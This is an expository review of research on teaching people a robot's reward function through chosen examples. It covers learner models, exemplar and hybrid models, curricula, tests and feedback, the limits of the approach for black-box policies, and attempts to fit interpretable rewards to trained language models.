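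Considering too many features did no harm in the simulations. Huang removed acceleration or turning from the car's reward, and learners that still considered all five features learned as well as before. However, she counted any candidate as correct if it had the right trade-offs among the four shared features, whatever weight it gave the fifth. A learner could therefore be counted as correct while believing the car avoids hard braking when it doesn't, which would sometimes lead to wrong predictions. Huang acknowledges that such candidates may not all be equally acceptable in practice.

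She then made the learners twice as cautious, by doubling the tolerance τ or halving the rate λ. Their belief in the true weights stayed close to zero whichever sequence they saw. Learners half as cautious as assumed did well with the sequences for reward and Euclidean distance, but they still couldn't learn from random scenes or from the exact learner's single scene.

An error of this size is quite likely. Huang and colleagues considered only powers of ten for τ and λ, so even the best available value could be wrong by a factor of about three. If a robot is unsure how cautious its passenger is, it should probably assume the passenger is more cautious than it expects. It would have to show more examples, but a less cautious passenger would still learn from them.

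The practical damage may be smaller than these results suggest. A learner who had narrowed the 1,000 candidates to 50 similar ones would give the true weights a probability of only 2%, but might still predict most merges correctly.

### Remembering similar scenes

People in the driving study did badly when they had seen only examples of the opposite of the correct strategy. This suggested to Huang that they weren't relying on the reward function alone. They might be learning the policy directly, or learning a different reward for each type of scene. They might also guess the car's strategy first and then choose the most likely trajectory within it.

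Huang modelled direct learning of the policy with an *exemplar model*, which predicts what will happen in a new case by comparing it with remembered cases. Psychologists use such models to explain how people sort things into categories. In her version, each trajectory that the car might take in a new scene gets the score

Σ (similarity of the scenes) × (similarity of the trajectories),

where the sum runs over the examples the person has seen. Two scenes have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same class, such as merging, and 0 otherwise. Two trajectories have a similarity of 0 if they follow different strategies. If they follow the same strategy, their similarity depends on the Euclidean distance between them. The printed formula uses the distance itself, which would make trajectories count as more similar the further apart they are, but Huang's explanation makes clear that she means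 the opposite.

Her *hybrid model* combines this score with a reward-based prediction, in which the person works out how likely a trajectory is under each candidate set of weights and averages the results by how likely they think each set is. The model takes the smaller of the two values, so the person expects a trajectory only if both their memory and their understanding of the reward support it.

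Suppose a passenger's beliefs about the weights give a 60% chance that the car will merge behind in a new scene and a 40% chance that it will merge ahead, but they have only ever seen it merge ahead. The exemplar model gives 0% to merging behind and 100% to merging ahead. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0% for merging behind and 40% for merging ahead, so after rescaling, the passenger is certain that the car will merge ahead. If they had seen one merge of each kind, the exemplar model would give 50% to both. The smaller values would be 50% and 40%, and after rescaling, the passenger would expect the car to merge behind with 56% probability.

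The model makes no prediction for someone who has never seen the car merge, because every trajectory then has exemplar and hybrid scores of 0. People who had seen no merges did better than those who had seen only the opposite strategy, so the formula needs another rule for unfamiliar classes of scene.

Huang compared the models with the confidence ratings that people had given each trajectory, averaged within each group:

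| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Reward inference (five learner models) | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Exemplars | 0.40 |
| Hybrid (one for each learner model) | 0.40 to 0.61 |

The best hybrid accounts for about 37% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 16% for exemplars alone, but the worst hybrid does no better than exemplars. Huang built the exemplar model after noticing the effect of coverage in these same ratings, and she didn't test it on new people or use the hybrid to select examples. She concludes that people rely on both ways of learning, but the ratings are group averages, so some people may have reasoned about rewards while others remembered scenes.

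### How people explain their predictions

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) found signs of both ways of learning in participants' comments. Participants watched a robot move around small grid worlds and then drew the path they thought it would take in new layouts. In one world, the robot had to deliver a package, and it lost a point for every step and more for entering mud. The researchers told participants which features mattered but not how much.

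One participant described weighing everything up to see what was "worth it or not", and another described memorising the patterns in each level. Two coders independently classified 47 comments. One judged that 25 described inferring rewards and 7 described imitation, while the other counted 27 and 9. The rest were unclear.

Imitation was more common when people had seen few examples. In a study with two or three examples per world, 32% of the comments described inferring rewards and 27% described imitation. With five examples, 68% described inferring rewards and 12% described imitation. However, the comments were optional, and the tutorial explained that the robot's score was a weighted sum of features, which may have encouraged people to think in terms of rewards.

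Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, got fuller evidence by requiring explanations. Twenty-five people wrote 363 explanations while learning about robots in two grid worlds. Fifteen people mostly wrote about features and their costs, and only two mostly referred back to earlier examples. Of the other eight, seven usually restated the task or said how confused they were, and one fitted no category.

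The people who wrote about costs generally predicted the robots better. Narayan suggests that reasoning about rewards helps people learn, or that people who naturally reason this way are better at the task. People may also have understood the robot first, and then found it easier to explain its path in terms of costs.

### A robot that infers how its user learns

Huang and colleagues looked for the one learner model that worked best across all users. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, propose that the robot find out which model fits each person. It starts with several possible learner models and a probability for each. In every round, it does the following:

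1. For each action it could take, it predicts the person's next beliefs under every learner model, and averages the predictions according to the models' probabilities.
2. It takes the action that gives the highest predicted belief in the truth.
3. It observes the person's actual beliefs and raises the probability of the models that predicted them well.

In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person watches a robot arm move towards a plate and has to judge whether its goal is the plate or a cup. Some people learn best from exaggerated motion and others from direct motion. The table shows how probable each group thinks each motion is if the goal is the plate, and how confident they would be that the goal is the plate after seeing that motion.

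| Motion towards the plate | Probability for exaggeration learners | Probability for direct-motion learners | Belief of exaggeration learners | Belief of direct-motion learners | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Slightly exaggerated | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Fully exaggerated | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The probabilities come from Losey and O'Malley. The beliefs are based on the assumptions that people start undecided, treat the two goals alike, and divide the remaining probability equally among three motions towards the cup. A robot that assigns equal probability to both learner models should exaggerate slightly, as the robot did in Losey and O'Malley's simulation. If the person's belief then rises to about 0.86, they probably learn from exaggeration, so the robot can exaggerate fully next time.

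In the simulations, this robot taught its goal faster than robots that assumed one learner model, and faster than a robot that averaged over both models without updating their probabilities. Even when it started with the wrong probabilities, after about five rounds it taught as well as a robot that was given the right model. Losey and O'Malley also describe a version that favours actions that help reveal how the person learns.

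They tested the teaching only on simulated people, who reported their exact beliefs and always followed one of the two models on the robot's list. A real passenger can't report how strongly they believe in each of 1,000 sets of weights. If people also combine rewards with remembered scenes, as Huang suspects, the robot's list needs to include a model of people who do both. Averaging over learner models may still be useful when a robot teaches several passengers at once, because it can't exaggerate for one of them without the others seeing it.

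### Examples in order of difficulty

Lee and colleagues kept a single learner model but questioned whether the most informative examples are the best ones for people. They started from SCOT, Brown and Niekum's set-cover method, which picks the few examples that an exact learner needs. A person may find these examples hard to understand because each reveals so much at once.

To measure how informative an example is, Lee and colleagues fix the overall scale of the weights and calculate the area of the region of weights that the example leaves possible. The smaller the area, the more informative the example and, they assumed, the more difficult. Their algorithm sorts the possible examples into six clusters by area. It takes examples from every second cluster and shows those with low information first, then medium, then high, before finishing with the examples SCOT selects.

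The algorithm ranks candidates from the same cluster first by how closely the scene resembles the previous one, then by how little clutter it contains. If only one patch of mud has changed and the robot now takes a different route, the person can see why.

In the first study, 54 people saw two or three examples per grid world, with low, medium or maximum information. They then drew the robot's path in six new layouts of each world. People who saw the low-information examples got 67% of the paths exactly right, compared with 65% for medium and 61% for maximum information. The differences weren't significant, but an exact learner would have done best with the maximum-information examples. People also tended to rate the most informative examples as the least informative.

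In the second study, 108 people saw five examples per world. One group saw them from easiest to hardest, another saw them from hardest to easiest, and a third saw only highly informative ones. The three groups did equally well overall (p = 0.98). On the hardest tests, the group that saw only highly informative examples got 46% right, compared with 34% for the group that started with easy ones (p = 0.05).

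Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. People did best on tests that resembled their examples, which suggests that some of them were copying the examples. The researchers' measure of information also ignores what the person already believes, so an example counts as equally informative the second time the person sees it.

On the hardest tests, people who saw simpler and more similar scenes got 45% right, compared with 31% for people who saw cluttered and dissimilar scenes (p < 0.001). The simpler, more similar scenes made no significant difference on easier tests or overall. People also found these scenes more puzzling. They couldn't rewatch earlier examples, and some mistook two similar scenes for the same scene with two different outcomes.

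### Examples that contradict expectations

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the same three researchers made the value of an example depend on what the person currently expects. Suppose the delivery robot loses 3 points for entering mud and 1 point for each step. The person first sees it take two extra steps to avoid mud, and learns that the penalty for mud is larger than the penalty for two steps. They might then expect it to avoid mud even when this takes four extra steps. The best next example therefore shows the robot going straight through mud when avoiding it would take four extra steps, because this teaches the person that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for four steps.

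Standard IRL may miss the value of this example. It compares the robot's path with paths that depart from it by a single action and then continue optimally. Some of these alternatives make no sense to a person, such as a robot that avoids the mud on the way out and walks through it on the way back. The new algorithm instead finds alternatives that the person might really expect:

1. It samples sets of weights that the person might currently believe in.
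2. For every possible example, it works out what path the person would expect under each of these sets.
3. It compares the expected paths with the robot's actual path to find which weights the example would rule out.
4. It shows the example that would rule out the largest area of possible weights, updates the person's assumed beliefs, and repeats until no example would rule out any more.

The researchers also tried introducing the features gradually. In the delivery world, they first taught the trade-off between mud and steps, then the one between recharging and steps, and finally all three features together.

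They recruited 216 people, divided them into four groups and kept 212. Everyone saw five to seven examples in each of three grid worlds and then drew the robot's path in six new layouts per world. The table gives the share of paths that each group got exactly right:

| Alternatives the algorithm considers | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
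| Single-action changes | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Single-action changes | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Paths the person might expect | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Paths the person might expect | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Taking people's expectations into account raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% on average (p = 0.048) but lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). It made no significant difference overall, and people reported more mental effort. The researchers suggest that the first few examples may have differed too much from what people expected.

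The breakdown by group fits this explanation. The whole loss on easy tests came from the people who had to learn about all the features at once. Those who were introduced to the features gradually scored 91%, as high as any group. Each technique may therefore depend on the other, but people taught with both scored only 68% overall, practically the same as the 67% scored by people taught with neither.

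In his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) reanalysed the results for each grid world. The gain on hard tests was significant only in the world where the robot could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each remaining step. There, taking expectations into account raised scores on hard tests from 27% to 49% but lowered them on easy tests from 77% to 59%. This world is difficult because the skateboard's value depends both on how far away it is and on how far the robot still has to go after picking it up.

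### Tests and feedback during teaching

The methods for choosing and ordering examples assume that the person learns what each example was meant to teach. Lee's thesis adds tests of whether they did. If someone draws a path through mud where the robot would make a two-step detour, they probably think the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two extra steps, and the robot can correct that belief.

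Lee tracks the person's beliefs with a *particle filter*, a large collection of possible sets of weights, each with a probability that the person holds it. The weights consistent with each example or test answer form a half-space. Sets of weights inside the half-space count as equally good explanations, while those outside lose more probability the further they are from the boundary.

This lets the model represent somebody who forgets a lesson. With an exact learner, the example and the wrong answer would give contradictory half-spaces, leaving no weights. If an answer conflicts strongly with the filter's current estimate, Lee's program adds new sets of weights from the region that the answer supports.

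The program divides the teaching into lessons. Each lesson covers a few related facts, such as that mud carries a larger penalty than two steps but a smaller one than four. The person watches examples and then takes a test. After a wrong answer, the program shows them the correct path, gives them another example aimed at the mistake, and tests them again. If they still get it wrong, the program keeps testing and correcting them until they get one right.

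Lee compared three ways of teaching in two grid worlds, with 68 people in each group. One group only watched examples. A second also took tests and saw corrections, and a third had all of this plus extra examples and repeated tests. The median total number of examples and tests was the same for every group, 11 in the delivery world and 22 in the skateboard world.

Lee measured *regret*, the number of points by which a person's path fell short of the robot's. Average regret was 0.42 with examples only, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full programme. The full programme reduced regret by 43% compared with examples alone (p = 0.027). The reduction came mainly from the skateboard world, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

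This is the most encouraging result among these remedies, but Lee also scored the paths as simply right or wrong and found no significant differences. People taught with the full programme seem to have made mistakes that lost less reward, though they did not clearly make fewer mistakes. Lee settled on regret after that null result, so the p-value somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence.

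The study gives little support for tailoring the examples to each person's mistakes. The full-programme group, the only one to get tailored examples, didn't do significantly better than the group given ordinary tests with corrections. Both groups had practised drawing paths, which the final test required, while the third group had only watched. Lee also ran the full programme first to find out how many examples and tests the other groups should get, so its participants took part at a different time.

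Tests can also make learning less pleasant. In the skateboard world, people who had tests and corrections without the extra help rated the usability of the teaching 2.64 out of 5, while people who only watched rated it 3.21 (p = 0.006).

#### Learning from wrong examples

Narayan's study builds on the version with tests and corrections. Research in mathematics classrooms suggests that pupils remember more if they explain their reasoning or correct someone else's mistake. Narayan therefore divided 39 people into three groups that took different kinds of tests while learning. One group only drew the robot's path, and another also explained it in writing. The third saw a wrong path, explained the error, and then drew and explained the right one. The wrong paths came from common mistakes people made in earlier research by Lee and his co-authors.

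Everyone took a final test straight away, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second one. The kind of test they had practised with made no significant difference to either result. Between the two final tests, the average number of correct paths rose in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that didn't.

Narayan's abstract describes this as better retention, but the change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups either (p = 0.59 for correct paths and 0.23 for regret). With 8 to 12 people per group at the second test, the study could have detected only a large effect. Its delayed test is still a useful addition.

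### Telling people the reward

A robot could also just state its weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that people would struggle to work out the robot's best behaviour from a list of numbers, especially with many features. The simulated car has weights of −64 for closeness and −0.5 for distance from the goal. To predict a merge from these numbers, a passenger would have to know how the car measures closeness, estimate it for every possible trajectory and compare the totals.

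How easily a person can apply a stated reward depends on the task. In a grid world, someone told that crossing mud is as bad as taking three steps can count the steps in a detour. A passenger in a self-driving car has no similar way to measure closeness to other cars, and may get a better sense of how small a gap the car will merge into by watching it merge a few times.

Narayan reports that earlier researchers found that numerical rewards overwhelmed people when the environment was complex. According to *Reasoning about Counterfactuals*, a 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan suggests that people understand a robot's policy better if demonstrations accompany its numerical reward. This doesn't show that examples alone would work better than numbers alone.

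*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares showing with telling by measuring how well people can correct the robot afterwards. A robot arm that has learned an imperfect reward either gives people a feature-based explanation or carries out a movement so that they can see what is wrong. They then demonstrate the task three times, and an IRL algorithm learns a reward from these demonstrations. The quality of that reward measures whether people understood the robot well enough to teach it, which is a different skill from predicting what it will do.

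Lee's grid-world studies already combine the two approaches, since the researchers told every participant the features and used examples to teach the weights. Huang's simulations suggest that this division is sensible, because missing a feature did so much harm. In the merging example, telling the passenger that the car also avoids hard acceleration would stop them from rejecting the true value of r.

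Words could also describe the direction of a trade-off, while examples show its extent. Huang imagines a dial that lets a passenger choose between efficient and defensive driving. Labels would explain what the dial does, and a few well-chosen scenes at each setting would show how closely the car merges and how long it will wait.

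## Why the method fails for black-box policies

Teaching a reward function by example assumes that the robot acts optimally under its reward weights. A planner that searches for the highest-scoring trajectory fits that assumption well, but many learned policies don't. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of neural networks that turn raw inputs, such as camera images, directly into probabilities over actions. Engineers can run such a network in any scene, but it need not contain anything that corresponds to closeness, delay or a trade-off between them.

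In her thesis, Huang limits the method to policies that perfectly optimise a reward, because only those policies are guaranteed to make consistent trade-offs across situations. This limit is stricter than necessary, since the method also works for some imperfect policies. For other imperfect policies, either there is nothing to teach or people would learn the wrong thing.

### No true weights to aim for

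The algorithm selects the scenes that most increase a learner's belief in the true weights, θ*, so someone must know θ* before running it.

Engineers can train a driving network by having it imitate recorded human driving. This training involves no reward function, so there is no θ* to communicate. The human drivers presumably had preferences, but not necessarily the same ones, so the network might copy a cautious driver in one kind of scene and an impatient driver in another.

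If engineers used reinforcement learning instead, they did have a reward function, but it describes the behaviour they wanted, which may differ from what the car learned. Teaching people that function could therefore mislead them about how the car will behave. Training only pushes a policy towards higher reward. Engineers may stop training too early, the policy may settle on a mediocre solution, or the rarest scenes may come up too seldom for the policy to learn what to do in them.

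Suppose the merging car was trained with r = 0.4, where r is the extra delay it should accept to avoid one unit of closeness. In scene A, a car that maximised this reward would merge ahead of the other car, but the trained policy merges behind. If the passenger is an exact learner and sees what the policy does, they will reject 0.4, the value they were meant to learn. If they instead see the behaviour that maximises the reward, they will learn the right value but then predict the car's behaviour wrongly.

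Selecting the examples makes this worse. A scene in which the policy departs from its training reward usually lowers the learner's belief in that reward, so the algorithm skips such scenes and picks ones in which the policy behaves as intended. The passenger would see a selection that makes the policy look better than it is and leaves out the departures a safety driver needs to see.

### Trade-offs that no weights explain

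Some set of reward weights might describe a black-box policy's behaviour even if nobody knows those weights in advance. But a policy can also make trade-offs that contradict each other, in which case no single set of weights describes them all.

A black-box policy might merge behind in scene A, which adds 0.4 of delay but avoids 0.6 of closeness. That choice is optimal only if r is above 2/3. The same policy might merge ahead in scene B, which saves 0.1 of delay but adds 0.7 of closeness. That choice is optimal only if r is below 1/7.

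An exact learner who considers r = 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 2 rejects all four and at least finds out that something is wrong. A learner with reward distance, a probabilistic effect and λ = 5 never rejects anything:

| r | Distance in scene A | Distance in scene B | Belief after both | Scenes this r predicts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.44 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.44 | A and B |
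| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.00 | B |

This learner has just watched the car merge behind in scene A, yet now gives 88% probability to rewards under which it would merge ahead there. Showing both scenes again raises the figure to 96%. Bayes' rule divides belief among the candidate rewards, which don't include "none of these", so more evidence only makes the learner surer of the candidates that fit least badly.

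A learner with a deterministic effect and a tolerance of 0.25 does even worse. Scene A rules out r = 0.1 and scene B rules out r = 1 and r = 2, so the learner becomes certain that r = 0.4, which gives the wrong prediction for both scenes.

A learner who uses Euclidean distance notices the contradiction, because merging ahead and merging behind look clearly different to them. They reject all four values, as the exact learner does. Examples chosen for a Euclidean learner worked best on people in the driving study, so a real passenger might also notice the contradiction. They might then stop thinking about trade-offs and remember what the car did in each scene, which would help them more here than any value of r.

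Some weights do fit both merges. In each scene, the policy does the opposite of what a car with r = 0.4 would do, so reversing the signs of that car's weights reproduces the policy's behaviour. The reversed weights would reward a car for getting close to others and for being late, so in an empty lane it would delay for as long as it could. Once the passenger has seen the policy drive the car promptly across an empty lane, the only weights that still fit are all zero.

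A more ordinary explanation for the two merges might be that the other vehicle in scene A is a lorry and the policy keeps well clear of lorries. With "closeness to a lorry" as a third feature, one set of weights could explain both merges. A policy is therefore inconsistent only relative to a list of features, and two scenes can't show whether the problem lies in the policy or in the list. Finding out requires checking whether the extra feature also predicts what the car does in further scenes.

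### Some reward always fits

Adding features in this way can explain any policy. For example, a reward function could give the robot one point whenever it takes the action that the policy would take in its current state, and nothing otherwise. The policy is optimal for this reward function because following the policy earns every available point.

A reward that lists the robot's favoured action in each state is useless for teaching. If the robot has 1,000 states, the list has 1,000 entries and only restates the policy. A person who has learned 999 of the entries knows nothing about the last one. A reward function helps people predict a robot only if it is much shorter than a list of everything the robot does.

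A more promising reply is to look for a short reward function that approximately fits the policy. Engineers can run the policy in many scenes, use IRL to fit weights to its behaviour, and then teach people those weights as though they were θ*. The teacher again has a reward function to teach, and the rest of the method can stay the same.

How much the passenger gains depends on how well the fitted weights predict the policy in scenes not used in the fit. For the contradictory policy, the value of r with the smallest total distance over both scenes is 1/7. A car with that value would still merge ahead in scene A and would have no preference in scene B, so teaching people this value would help them little.

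### Fitting a reward with the wrong assumptions

To infer a reward from behaviour, an IRL algorithm must assume a *behavioural model*, a rule for how the reward produces the behaviour. The rule might be that the agent always acts optimally, or that it usually does but makes mistakes at a certain rate. If the agent follows a different rule, the model is *misspecified*. For a black-box policy, any simple rule is probably wrong to some degree.

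Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how much damage this can do. They had human demonstrators in mind, but their mathematics applies to any agent whose behaviour can be written as a policy. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

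One of their theorems gives the condition under which small departures from the assumed behaviour are harmless. Rewards that differ by more than a chosen amount must lead to policies that differ by more than the size of the departures. Otherwise, a slight change in the agent's behaviour could suggest a very different reward.

They then prove that the usual models of error-prone agents don't meet this condition if the list of possible rewards is long enough. The condition fails because some rewards make hardly any difference to the agent. For example, a driver who makes mistakes at the rate λ = 5, and whose weights are a hundredth of those of the car with r = 0.4, merges ahead 50.2% of the time in scene A. A driver with the opposite weights, who likes closeness and delay, merges ahead 49.8% of the time. Anyone who misjudges these rates by half a percentage point could infer the opposite of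 the driver's real preferences.

Most IRL algorithms assume that the agent discounts later rewards at a known rate, which can be just as misleading. Suppose that a candidate reward gives a robot 900 points for entering a certain square and takes away 1,000 when it leaves one step later. If points lose 10% of their value per step, the loss is worth 900 on entry, so the gain and the loss cancel out and the robot behaves as if neither existed. An algorithm that assumes a 10% discount therefore can't determine whether they are part of the reward.

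If the robot really discounts by 9%, the loss is worth 910, and the robot loses 10 points on every visit to the square, as much as the best goal in Huang's grid world is worth. The amounts could be 100 times as large, so an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate can have a large effect. Skalse and Abate prove that the usual models can't guarantee an error below 0.5 if either the discount rate or the model of how actions change the world is even slightly wrong. A wrong estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes does no harm, as long as the agent makes them in the way the model assumes.

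These are worst-case results that rely on very long lists of possible rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the list might avoid some of them, but point out that the true reward has to stay on the list. A black-box policy may not have a true reward.

The definition of a harmless mistake also leaves out policies that are impossible under the assumed model. The contradictory merging policy is one example if the learner assumes optimal driving and allows only positive values of r. The result then depends on how the algorithm handles a contradiction.

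A passenger also needs less than these theorems require. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using IRL to imitate an agent, where the wrong reward is fine if it produces the right behaviour, and using it to find the agent's true reward. A passenger doesn't need the car's true reward, but does need one that predicts what the car will do in new situations. Two rewards that agree in every scene used for the fit can disagree in a new one.

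Some evidence suggests that better assumptions help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

An algorithm could learn the reward and the behavioural model together from the same data. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this always allows degenerate solutions if the algorithm simply prefers the simplest combination of the two. For example, a car that drives as well as possible by one reward behaves exactly like a car that drives as badly as possible by the opposite reward, and neither description is much longer than the other.

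### Rewards fitted to language models

Researchers have recently tried to fit rewards to trained neural networks, including language models. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as its state and the next piece of text as its action. Developers often train these models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which one network learns from people's judgements how to score responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. If the researchers choose the scoring network, they can compare it with the reward they recover.

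In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, then fitted a reward to each. Like the car's reward, each fitted reward was a weighted sum of features, but these features were numbers from inside the network with no obvious meaning to a person.

On 500 new sentences that people had labelled as toxic or not, the fitted rewards agreed with the labels 84% and 89% of the time. These figures don't measure how well the rewards predict what the models will write. They also don't measure closeness to the training reward, because the fitted rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did. Joselowitz and colleagues also fitted the rewards to score non-toxic sentences above toxic ones, so they built in the preference that IRL was supposed to discover.

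Using the fitted reward to train a fresh model is a better test. Before RLHF, the smaller model had a 12.4% probability of writing something toxic on a standard set of prompts. Training with the original reward lowered this to 6.7%, and the fitted reward lowered it to 6.2%. The larger model barely changed with either reward, from 23.7% to about 22%. So the fitted reward can have a similar average effect, though two models that are equally toxic on average may respond quite differently to the same prompt.

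Joselowitz and colleagues also found that many different rewards fitted about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. They see this as an advantage because developers can choose the version that suits them. A teacher could choose one too, but would first have to check that the alternatives make the same predictions in the cases that matter.

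The most relevant result for black-box policies comes from a smaller model that had not learned to avoid toxic text in training. The reward fitted to it matched people's labels only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and gave toxic and harmless sentences average scores of about 406 and 407. Fresh models trained with this reward became more toxic, at 16.5%. The original training reward didn't explain the smaller model's behaviour, and IRL didn't find another clear objective.

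In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model and five known training rewards. For each prompt, they gave a reward network one response from the model after RLHF and four from the model before it, and trained the network to score the post-RLHF response highest. In their theory, a response's score measures how much more likely RLHF made it, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

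Any two models differ in this way, whether or not the second optimises anything simple, so a reward of this kind always exists, as the state-by-state reward does. The interesting question is how well a network trained on only some of the responses scores new ones.

The fitted rewards ranked responses much as the training rewards did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.89, and agreed with them on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. Beigi and colleagues then trained the earlier model with each fitted reward. GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to those of the original trained model 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, so the new models were about as good as the original.

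But two models can be equally good and still behave differently. Beigi and colleagues also measured how far each model's probabilities over responses were from the original trained model's. Training with the fitted reward reduced this distance from the earlier model's 0.046 to 0.024. By that measure, about half of the difference in behaviour remained, even though the new model had made up most of the difference in reward.

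A method that trained directly on the responses, without an explicit reward, got slightly closer, at 0.018. Fitting a reward first may therefore be unnecessary if the aim is only to reproduce a policy. Beigi and colleagues argue that the advantage of an explicit reward is that people can inspect it.

That takes further work, because their fitted reward is itself a neural network with roughly 100 million parameters. They used a second network to break its internal numbers down into features, only a few of which are active for any one response. The score is then approximately a weighted sum again:

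score = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + a constant,

where each f is how active a feature is and each ω is its weight. Another language model described the features linked to known faults by looking at the text that activated them most. For a model that had learned to give overlong answers, there were 22 such features, including ones for redundant restatement and unnecessary caveats.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a reward that one could teach by example. The features have names, and their weights stay the same from one response to the next. But a person would have to learn a great many features, and even five were hard to teach in the driving study. Beigi and colleagues used the features to detect and correct bad responses, and didn't test whether knowing them helps people predict the model's behaviour. They also needed access to the pre-RLHF model and examples of the faults they were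 looking for.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward readable from the start by having a language model write candidate reward functions as code and improve them over many rounds until they fit an expert's behaviour. The paper reports that the rewards were accurate and produced strong policies in simulated robot control, a grid world with written instructions, and tasks on a phone. Code may be a better description than weights when a rule has exceptions, such as keeping clear of lorries. However, the demonstrations came from experts, whose behaviour is more likely to be explained by a simple reward function than a half-trained network's is.

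A learned reward can fit a robot's behaviour without making sense to people. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests checking learned rewards against models of how people infer motives, including the naïve utility calculus. This check would suit a robot that has to explain itself to a passenger, since the passenger will use the same kind of intuition to infer the robot's motives.

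### When a nearly optimal policy is still teachable

Huang requires the policy to be perfectly optimal, which rules out nearly every learned policy, but examples can still teach the reward function when the policy makes small mistakes. Suppose the car with r = 0.4 reliably chooses the better option when the two costs differ by at least 0.05, and is unpredictable when they are closer. The costs differ by 0.16 in scene A and 0.18 in scene B, so the car drives just as a perfect optimiser would, and the passenger learns the same thing from it. The passenger's predictions will then be right except in near ties, where the car's choices are unpredictable.

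The scenes have to be chosen with more care, though. A learner who knows that the car's choices can lose up to 0.05 can't reject a value of r under which the observed choice loses less than that. In scene B, a car with r = 0.1 would lose only 0.03 by merging behind, so this learner can't rule out r = 0.1.

The teacher can fix this by changing the scene. If merging behind added 0.18 of delay instead of 0.1, a car with r = 0.4 would still merge behind, with a margin of 0.10. A car with r = 0.1 would lose 0.11 by merging behind, which is enough for the learner to rule out r = 0.1. Scenes where the options score almost equally suit an exact learner watching a perfect optimiser, but they are the worst scenes to show when the policy makes small mistakes, because the policy is most likely to choose the wrong option in them.

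So a nearly optimal policy is teachable if, in some scenes, the wrong weights would cause a clearly larger loss than the policy's own mistakes do. This is close to Skalse and Abate's condition that very different rewards must lead to noticeably different behaviour. Their theorem has to cover every reward on the list, but a teacher only has to separate the few that a passenger might plausibly believe in, and can search thousands of scenes for ones that separate them.

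The kind of mistake the policy makes also matters. Occasional mistakes unrelated to the scene tend to average out over several examples. The probabilistic learner with reward distance that Huang and colleagues describe can tolerate these, as maximum-entropy IRL can, but not a policy that makes the same mistake every time it meets a certain kind of scene. The contradictory policy did this, and repeating its examples only raised the learner's confidence in the wrong rewards.

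Engineers can test whether a reward function predicts a black-box policy's behaviour before they try to teach it to people. They can run the policy in a large number of simulated scenes, fit reward weights to half of them, and count how often those weights predict the policy's strategy in the other half. They should leave out uneventful scenes, which make up two-thirds of the scenes in Huang and colleagues' simulator. With those included, a reward that predicted all of the uneventful scenes correctly and only half of the others would score 83%. If the fitted weights predict the remaining scenes well, the robot can teach those weights and show people the main exceptions separately.

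### Teaching the policy itself

If no short reward fits, one could instead teach the policy directly, an option Huang considers in her thesis. She lets θ* stand for the policy's parameters, such as all the weights in a neural network. Each example is now a state and the action the policy takes there, and the learner uses Bayes' rule as before.

With a black-box policy, the teacher knows which policy it has to teach, and that policy need not be optimal. But the examples teach people almost nothing. Huang argues that if the network is flexible enough to represent any policy, each example shows what it does in one state and leaves its behaviour in all other states undetermined.

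Suppose a robot has 1,000 states and can take one of two actions in each. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies, and every example halves the number, so n examples leave 2^(1000−n). In any state the person hasn't seen, exactly half of the remaining policies choose each action, so after 900 examples they still have to guess in the other 100 states. Selecting the examples carefully can't help, because it makes no difference which ones the robot shows first.

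Suppose that the 1,000 states are merging scenes and that the car minimises a weighted sum of closeness and delay. Each scene has at most one break-even value of r, so there are at most 1,001 different policies. An exact learner needs only two examples to identify the right one, the scenes whose break-even points lie closest to the car's r on either side. Knowing the form of the reward lets the person rule out almost every policy before they have seen the car move. Without that restriction, choosing examples well helps very little.

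Real networks are less arbitrary than this because they tend to respond in similar ways to similar inputs. People also expect this, and assume that a car that brakes for one pedestrian will brake for the next. If the 1,000 states fell into 20 groups and the policy always took the same action within a group, there would be only 2²⁰ possible policies, about a million. A person who knew the groups could learn the right policy from 20 examples, one from each group.

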